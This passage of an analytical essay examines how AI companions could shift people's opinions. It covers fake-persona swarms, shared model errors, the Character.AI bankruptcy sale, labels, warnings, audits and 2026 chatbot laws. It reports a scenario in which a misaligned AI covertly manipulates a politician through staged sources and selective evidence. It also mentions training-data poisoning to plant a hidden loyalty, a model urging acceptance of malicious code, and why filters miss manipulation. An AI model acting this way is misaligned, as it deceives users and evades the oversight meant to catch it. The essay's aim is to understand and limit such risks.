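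The experiment does not show that people are this discreet with those closest to them. Nobody published anything, and a man who would never post a conspiracy theory online may well bring it up with his wife over dinner. Ordinary political opinions are also less embarrassing than conspiracy theories, so a person whose companion has convinced her that the tram line is worth the money has little reason to hide that opinion.

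### Several personas with the same opinion

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe a threat that would not depend on people passing anything on. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that keep their identities and memories over time and work towards a shared goal with little human supervision. The agents vary what they write and adapt to people's responses. One operator could run thousands of personas across many communities. People would then hear the same opinion from several apparently independent sources and take it for the majority view.

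Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe "conditional claims". They have evidence that AI can write persuasive text and that fabricated videos appeared in several election campaigns in 2024. They also point to a pro-Russian network that copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. They have no measurements of a swarm changing opinion in a real community. The operation whose effects they cite, Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, had no detectable effect on opinions. Their argument that AI could overcome the limits of such campaigns, which depended on human labour, is a projection.

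They also suggest that swarms could tip social norms, citing the experiments in which a committed minority of about a quarter got groups to adopt a new name for a face. An operator would need to add 34 personas to make up a quarter of an online community with 100 human members, which would cost very little. But the researchers paid participants to agree, which nobody does in a real community, and the members there may hardly notice 34 newcomers.

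There is better evidence that people are poor at telling repetition from independent agreement. *Adherence to Misinformation on Social Media Through Socio-Cognitive and Group-Based Processes* (2022) describes research in which people found a claim about as credible when five articles relied on one source as when each relied on a different one. This held even when researchers told people to pay attention to the sources. *Here's Your Evidence* (2024) mentions that this may be because people assume different sources are never fully independent. It also notes that AI fact-checkers were more effective when they cited several original sources, so people do not always ignore the difference.

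*Influence of Repetition through Limited Recall* (2022) reports an experiment with a photograph of a dress that some people see as black and blue and others as white and gold. Participants read messages from people who said which colours they saw, and were paid to estimate how many people saw each. Some messages were shown up to six times. Rereading a message from the same person adds no information, but repeating one side's messages still gave that side more influence over the estimates. A single companion that keeps returning to a subject might gain influence through the same mistake, even if its user knows it is only one source.

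Several AIs can also have more influence than one when people know they are AIs. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 94 people discussed two social issues, including whether to allow self-driving cars on public roads, with one, three or five AI agents. The arguments were the same regardless of the number of agents. When the agents disagreed with them, people who talked with three moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who talked with one moved 0.16 points away from it. Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and some people who talked with five moved further from the agents' view.

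In one small study, people felt more pressure to agree with several agents than with one, but did not see the group as a better source of information. One participant compared a group of five to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". This suggests that people may count several AIs as several contacts when they want to fit in, but not when they are checking whether something is true.

*More Isn't Always Better* also suggests that people treat agreement between AIs as evidence. In this study, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people to make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five AIs. Each adviser was right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five did not improve their accuracy further. When the advisers agreed, people relied on them too much, even though the advisers could all be wrong.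 A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to go along with the others. An operator who controls all the personas around someone can make sure none of them dissents.

The personas could also pretend to persuade one another. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people watched a humanoid robot persuade another agent. Their liking for a topic shifted more than when the robot tried to persuade them directly. A swarm could stage many such changes of mind, though a laboratory experiment with a robot is weak evidence for how people would react to them online.

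### People and AI in the same network

Few experiments have put people and AI agents into one network and tracked how an opinion spread through it. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), a review of research on such networks, calls our understanding of them "in its infancy". Most of the studies it covers concern tasks rather than beliefs. In one, bots helped groups of people coordinate.

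An exception is *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, in which Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) studied how statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease spread across a grid of 25 positions. At each position, a participant read the statements from neighbouring positions, chose the one the group would be most likely to agree with, and rewrote it. A new participant then took over the position. The researchers repeated this eight times with people only, with Grok only, and with an equal mix of the two.

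The mixed network ended with the least disagreement. Its polarisation score was 0.20, compared with 0.45 for the human network and an average of 0.36 for the networks of AIs. Nearly half of the statements at the start denied a link between red meat and disease, but by the end the mixed network had none. Gaubert and colleagues suggest that AI may help people find common ground.

However, they ran the human network and the mixed one only once each, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. They also asked people what the group would agree with, which people can answer without changing their own opinions. Less disagreement isn't always an improvement, either. Hemmatian and colleagues note that groups whose members influence each other usually reach a consensus, but that it tends to be accurate only if no small set of members has too much influence. That condition may fail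 if copies of one model hold half of the positions.

Networks made up only of AI agents are cheaper to study. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told copies of a small language model how many of their ten peers accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston. The agents seldom accepted a claim until enough peers had, much as in complex contagion. In simulations with 30 agents, a claim spread to an average of 67% of them in clustered networks and 43% in random ones. Once all the agents agreed, they still agreed after the researchers removed the committed believers who had persuaded them.

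These agents may be a poor substitute for people. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) repeated a study of human beliefs with 12 language models. The models started with a different spread of opinions from people, and they generally conformed more to those around them than people did. Banerjee and Moghaddas's results may therefore be more useful for predicting how teams of AI agents will behave than how a belief will spread among people with AI companions.

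### Companions that share a model

Suppose a woman asks three friends whether the tram line will lose money, and all three say yes. Their agreement is fairly good evidence if each of them worked it out alone, but if they all asked AI companions that run on the same model, she may have heard one answer three times. Her friends might not mention the companions, and they may sincerely believe they reached the conclusion themselves.

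Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much this matters for AI forecasters. They use ρ for the correlation between the mistakes of any two forecasters. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. A group of N forecasters then contains as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

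independent ones. For ten copies of a small Llama model answering factual questions, ρ was 0.70, which makes them worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ. Mixing models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.40, which makes ten of them worth about 2.2.

Much of the similarity comes from the stage of training in which companies teach models to give answers people prefer. In one comparison, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Begin and colleagues think it pushes different copies towards the same preferred answer.

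Choosing a companion from another company may therefore help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed about a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

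Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

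How surprising such figures are depends on what they are compared with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that some questions are harder than others, so models will often fail on the same ones even if they have nothing else in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a well-known claim that models give very similar answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They concluded that much of the similarity arose because the models were all answering the same question. Some similarity remained after they accounted for this, but different instructions made the answers more varied.

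Shared errors matter to a network only if people adopt them. Spiro looked for this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT. The forecasts moved towards what the models would have predicted, but this could be because both moved towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Spiro estimated, and experienced forecasters are probably less likely than most people to accept what a chatbot tells them. Before ChatGPT existed, the forecasters had already made errors in much the same subjects as the models later did, so the models may have learned some of these errors from people.

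Companions that share a model can still tell their users different things. If they tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, a supporter of the tram line and an opponent may each hear they are right. The shared model would then affect which side people take less than it affects the facts and arguments they use. Both might quote the same wrong figure for the line's cost, and neither would have a reason to check it, because the other side had heard it too.

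## Who controls an AI companion, and what limits its influence

Even a companion that has its user's attention every evening will not campaign for or against a tram line unless someone or something gives it that aim. The aim could come from the company that runs the companion, from an outsider who buys, pressures or deceives that company, or from the model itself. A safeguard against one of these sources may not work against another. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, for example, instructing an AI to argue accurately cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by about two thirds, but a company that wants to mislead its users can delete that instruction.

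### The company and its buyers

The company that runs a companion chooses the model, writes its instructions and stores what users confide in it. It can also sell all of this. Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the assets included private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. They also included location data and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged.

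Some users had reason to expect that their conversations would stay private, though only the company could ensure that. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) quotes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist when two consumer groups tested it: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

The first bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm registered in Delaware the day before Character.AI selected it. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's backer confidential, arguing that disclosure could reveal the backer's investment strategy. For at least a few weeks, users could not find out who might soon be running their companions. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, later reported that the firm belongs to a venture fund managed by Octave Advisors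 in New York.

A coalition of states had already told the court in October that it was worried about the company's safety and privacy practices, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* (2026). The states asked for nine conditions on user data. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's template sale contract contained none of them. The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November included promises from Character.AI about privacy and users' consent, but these expired when the sale closed. According to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, the contract also required a court order that allowed the chats to be transferred without asking users again and freed the buyer from liability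 for past conversations.

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia then objected that state law bars the company from selling users' personal information. They were most concerned about sensitive chats and chats that users wrote as minors, and asked the court to exclude at least these from any sale.

Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's auction with a bid worth over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Adults' chat histories will move to the new owner, but under-18s' accounts and data will not. Character.ai denies that this is a sale to a data buyer, saying that Smirks and Pangs intends to run the service and that users will keep their characters and past conversations. The court has yet to approve the deal and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. Character.ai expects to complete the sale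 around the end of the month.

Nothing suggests that the buyer plans to influence anyone's opinions, but the price gives an idea of what it would cost someone who did. About 19 million of the American accounts are registered to adults, so the bid comes to

$32 million ÷ 19 million ≈ $1.70 per account

which is less than half of the $3.68 that Chen, Kalla and colleagues paid to start a single political conversation. Many of the accounts must be dormant, and the bid also covers the brand, the AI models and users in other countries. Still, it may be cheaper to buy an audience that already talks to its companions than to recruit one.

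### Outsiders who do not own the company

An outsider can also influence a companion without buying the company. An advertiser could pay for favourable mentions, like the restaurant in Burtell and Woodside's example. A government could threaten a company with fines or a ban unless its companions avoided certain subjects. In both cases the company knows about the arrangement and has a reason to hide it from users.

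Someone could also deceive the company. The pro-Russian network that Schroeder and colleagues describe seems to be trying this with its copied articles. A more ambitious attacker might tamper with the training data to give a model a hidden loyalty. A deceived company is a victim too and would want to find and fix the problem, so safeguards that depend on its cooperation are more useful against deception than against a paying customer.

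### An aim that nobody intended

The LessWrong forum essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend) could persuade people mainly by being useful to them. The AI systems it describes are far more capable than today's companions. They outperform people at every remote job and speed up AI research a hundredfold.

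In the essay's main example, an AI tries to make a politician distrust a longtime adviser. It tells him that the adviser is undermining him. The politician's chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work, a think tank publishes graphs that make the adviser's record look poor, and constituents send angry emails. The AI has written, selected or amplified much of what these seemingly separate sources say. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI gives him the weakest it can find. He listens to the AI because he once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and his state had to pay $40 million for repairs as a result.

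The essay answers three objections to this story. The first is that governments will adopt AI too slowly for it to reach the people who matter, but many officials already use it to summarise bills and prepare for debates. The second is that people are stubborn. The essay's answer is that they believe sources that have served them well, and that an official who stops to check everything will fall behind rivals who don't. The third is that the truth will come out, but the AI may decide which documents the official sees and how it summarises them, and people often keep false beliefs that everyone around them shares. The AI may not have to lie, because it can choose which true facts to mention. The essay limits its argument to claims that are slightly strange, not obvious falsehoods such as 1 + 1 = 3.

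One reader replied that politicians already depend on human experts who exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases, and that democracies have survived these experts' influence. The reader expected AI advisers to cause similar trouble unless decision-makers could no longer follow events and had to defer to the AI on nearly everything. The reader also expected developers to control what their models say on the biggest questions, such as whether AI is misaligned. The essay's author answered that a human expert can seldom mislead many decision-makers at once, and that those decision-makers have so far done most of the important thinking themselves. The reader accepted that deference would be tempting if AI were that capable, but thought this problem came from relying on competent advisers and had little to do with persuasion.

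The AI in the essay gains trust because its advice keeps turning out to be right, but a companion may rarely gain trust this way if its user mostly wants company. Another reader compared extreme persuasion to falling in love with someone you know is bad for you, and predicted that an AI could instil strong feelings about any topic within three months. This claim is the most relevant to companions, but the reader gave no evidence for it. An ordinary assistant barely changed its users' opinions in eight weeks of covert argument, though those users had no particular reason to love it.

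The essay's other evidence is mostly historical analogy, such as tobacco executives who kept insisting that smoking was safe. Jones, Wong and colleagues provide some experimental support. Their assistant could still persuade people of a wrong answer after giving them four right ones. The AI Security Institute also reported that a model tried to talk a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, which shows that AI can try to persuade people without authorisation. Neither the experiment nor the incident comes close to a month-long campaign against an adviser.

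To make such campaigns harder, the essay suggests having AI systems with conflicting goals check one another's claims, preventing copies of a model from sharing a large memory, and having outside researchers test models for lies and publicise what they find. It argues that training models to seek the truth is less promising, because a model that is already deceiving people has come through safety training that should have prevented this, and more of the same training may not help.

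In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes suspected that the larger danger might come after developers had solved alignment in a narrow sense, so that AI did what they asked but they lacked the wisdom to use its persuasive power well. A companion could then convince millions of people of a mistaken moral view without lying and without anyone intending harm, so a second AI would have no lie to expose.

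### Labels and warnings

The most common proposal is to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but this alone seems to do little to make a message less persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Isabel Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a short AI-written argument about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The arguments moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. The label did not significantly change this effect, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it, even though 92% said they believed the label.

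The researchers had chosen issues on which people did not hold very firm views, and a label that calls the AI an "expert" may reassure readers as much as it warns them. But a label might even help an AI persuade, since Tomaino's participants argued back less when they thought their partner was an AI.

A label might still affect whether people agree to listen. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine that a campaign contacted them about an issue they cared about. Either a person or a chatbot made contact, to either inform or persuade them. In both countries, people found contact from a chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy, and trusted the organisation behind it less. They objected similarly to open persuasion. However, the chatbot did not detectably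 reduce their willingness to take part in the conversation. People were judging an imaginary campaign, and they might be more forgiving towards a companion they already like.

Disclosing that a companion is an AI may do more to prevent covert relationships than to weaken its arguments. Kleinert and colleagues found that people felt less close to a partner they believed was an AI. Disclosure also rules out claims that only a human could make, such as the invented neighbour's worry about his rent.

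Warning people that an AI may try to persuade them looks more promising. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested this on 3,208 Americans in two experiments. Some participants first read a few sentences explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Everyone then exchanged at least three rounds of messages with an AI that tried to change their minds.

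In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and the warning reduced the shift in their attitudes by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The same warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for reduced the shift by 3.5 points, which was not detectably more than the general warning alone.

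Across both experiments, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). The true reduction in persuasion may be larger. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, and in most cases the AI argued against the participant's first answer, so a milder second answer would look like persuasion. Some of the 8.4-point shift among people who saw no warning was therefore probably not persuasion, and a warning could not have prevented that part.

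The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally, so they do not seem to have worked by making people dismiss AI altogether. But Orchinik and Rand did not test whether people also became more resistant to good advice, or whether a warning's effect lasts. Participants read the warning just before a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. A companion's user might see the same warning every evening for a year and stop noticing it, or the companion might tell her that the warning is about other chatbots.

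Gallegos and colleagues tested written messages, while Orchinik and Rand tested conversations, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, together they suggest that people need to know what an AI may be trying to do, and that they don't learn this from finding out it is an AI.

### Limits on design

Companies can make companions less influential, most obviously by reducing relationship-seeking behaviour such as claiming to have feelings or making users feel guilty for saying goodbye. Users in Kirk and colleagues' trial liked the warmest AI less than a moderately warm one, so a company might lose few customers by making this change.

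But reducing warmth may not reduce influence much. In the same trial, people's reliance on the AI depended more on whether they talked to it about their own lives than on its warmth. A rule against those conversations would defeat the purpose of a companion and would leave many people with nobody to turn to late at night.

Limits on memory may not reduce influence much either. In experiments, notes about users and arguments tailored to them added little persuasive effect, though no experiment tested a companion that had listened to someone for years. But memory limits would protect users if the company changed owners. If Character.AI had deleted chats after three months unless the user chose to keep them, it would have had far fewer to sell.

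Advertising may be the easiest kind of influence to regulate, because payments leave records. A rule could require companies to keep paid messages out of the conversation and show them in a separate, labelled space, as newspapers do. A companion could still recommend a restaurant, but the restaurant could not pay for the recommendation. Such a rule would not stop an owner from using the companion to promote its own political opinions, because that involves no payment.

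### What filters miss

Companies use automatic filters to catch dangerous conversations, but these work only when the text itself looks harmful, as instructions for making a bomb do. A manipulative message can be one that any good friend might send, such as "Have you thought about what it will do to your rent?" This is probably why the filter that Gressel and colleagues tested missed nearly all of their romance-baiting conversations.

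A persuasive aim may be visible only across many conversations. If a companion tells nearly all its users about the tram line's cost but few about its benefits, each conversation can be accurate and polite while the whole set is biased. An auditor could look for this by opening test accounts that express opposing views and comparing the replies, much as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with Grok. If a neutral companion favours each side of an issue half the time, the auditor would need about 200 independent test conversations for an 80% chance of detecting a companion that favours the same side 60% of the time.

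Such audits would be cheap, but a companion might behave differently with someone who has used it for two years than with a new test account. To check for that, an auditor would need access to real conversations, which are among the most private records people create. The company could run the comparison itself and publish only totals, but users would then have to trust the party most likely to have introduced the bias.

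### The law in December 2026

Legislators have concentrated on children, self-harm and disclosure. American states considered nearly 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws on companion chatbots that 12 states had passed by September. The table compares two of these laws with a later one from New York and the rules in the European Union and China.

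| Rule | Main duties | Who is covered | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 (2025) | Disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would be misled; have a protocol for suicide and self-harm | Operators of companion chatbots, with extra duties towards users they know are minors | Persuasion |
| New York's companion law, in force since 2025 | Tell users at the start and every three hours that they are not talking to a human; have a self-harm protocol | Operators of AI companions, for users of any age | Persuasion, and special protection for minors |
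| New York's law on minors, from 1 January 2027 | Avoid a dozen "unsafe" features; check users' ages | Companion chatbots used by under-18s | Adults |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Do not impair people's ability to make informed decisions through manipulation or deception that is likely to cause significant harm | Anyone who supplies or uses such a system in the EU | Open argument, and influence without significant harm |
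| EU AI Act, duty of disclosure | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | Providers of AI that interacts with people | What the AI is trying to achieve |
| China's draft rules (December 2025) | Do not use misleading information or "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions; remind users that they are talking to AI | Providers of human-like AI services to the public in China | Influence that the state approves of |

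The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion by what it can do, such as meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship, and exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. This definition seems broad enough to include ChatGPT. The bill also requires operators to remind users they know are minors every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The bill would not stop a companion from urging a user every evening to vote for a particular candidate, as long as the user knew it was an AI.

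The "reasonable person" test could also fail the people most at risk. Thongbue Wongbandue, who died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot, had become confused after a stroke. A company might argue that most people would have understood the notice at the top of his chat. Washington's law, which takes effect in 2027, addresses this case more directly. It requires companies to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, no matter who the user is. Several other states forbid such claims only when the user is a minor.

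Protection for minors is expanding quickly. A law that California's governor signed in September 2026 requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The laws he signed that day also limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). New York's new law bars chatbots from pretending to be human when they talk with users under 18 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The state's attorney general can sue violators. Penalties could include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

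Some American rules address persuasion more directly. Ten of the 12 laws that Tobey and colleagues compared give minors extra protection, which generally includes measures against emotional manipulation. Several forbid chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, which removes one false reason to trust them. An older California law, from 2018, forbids people to deceive someone into a purchase or a vote by using a bot that hides its artificial identity, but a company can comply by disclosing the bot. None of the duties common to the 12 laws limits what an openly artificial companion may argue to an adult.

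The EU's ban on manipulation covers adults and has applied since February 2025. A companion would probably break it by pretending to be suicidal to get a user's savings, but probably not by using selected but accurate facts to change his mind about immigration. He could still make an informed decision, and it would be hard to identify a significant harm. The EU's political advertising rules help expose hidden motives by requiring paid political messages to carry a label and name their sponsor. They don't cover a company that promotes its own opinions without calling it advertising.

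The Chinese draft goes furthest in regulating the relationship itself. It would bar providers from designing services to replace human contact, control users' psychology or create dependence, and would require them to prompt users to take a break after two hours. It would stop providers from giving users' conversations to third parties without consent, except where the law allows it, a protection that Character.AI's customers lacked. But it also calls for training data that reflect "core socialist values", which would give the government more say in what companions tell users.

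All of these laws need a company to sue or fine. They give a bankrupt firm's next owner some duties, but they will not deter a scam compound in Myanmar or a foreign intelligence service, because both already break other laws.

### Objections to limiting influence

Adults may want a companion with opinions. A Catholic might choose one that encourages him to go to Mass, and a smoker might ask hers to nag her until she quits. A rule against persuasion would take away these choices, even though both users made them knowingly. Respect for autonomy can also support regulation, since many people Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed saw unrequested persuasion as a threat to their freedom. Neither argument justifies hiding a companion's aims from its user.

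Restrictions could also deprive people of support. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, talking with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking with another person, at least in the short term. But Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness. Whichever effect is larger over several years, some people would suffer if their companion suddenly became cold or forgot them. In the Character.AI sale, deleting every adult's chats would protect their privacy but also erase relationships that some of them value.

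The hardest objection to answer is that influence and advice often look the same. If a woman asks her AI companion whether to leave her husband, any answer may affect what she does, and so may a refusal. Legislators sometimes want companions to influence people. All 12 state laws require self-harm protocols, which are meant to change what a person in crisis does.

It may be easier to regulate why a companion recommends something than how the recommendation affects the user. One test is whether the recommendation would change if the company's interests changed and the user's stayed the same. If a companion recommends a restaurant only while the restaurant pays the company, it is advertising. A companion that would urge a smoker to quit no matter who owned the company is probably giving advice. Regulators could apply this test by examining contracts, payments and written instructions, without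 reading anyone's private conversations.

The test would not detect a misaligned model, whose aims appear in no contract, or a companion that sincerely gives bad advice. It also works poorly for flattery. A companion may agree with everything its user says because agreement keeps him subscribed, but he may have chosen the companion because it agrees with him.
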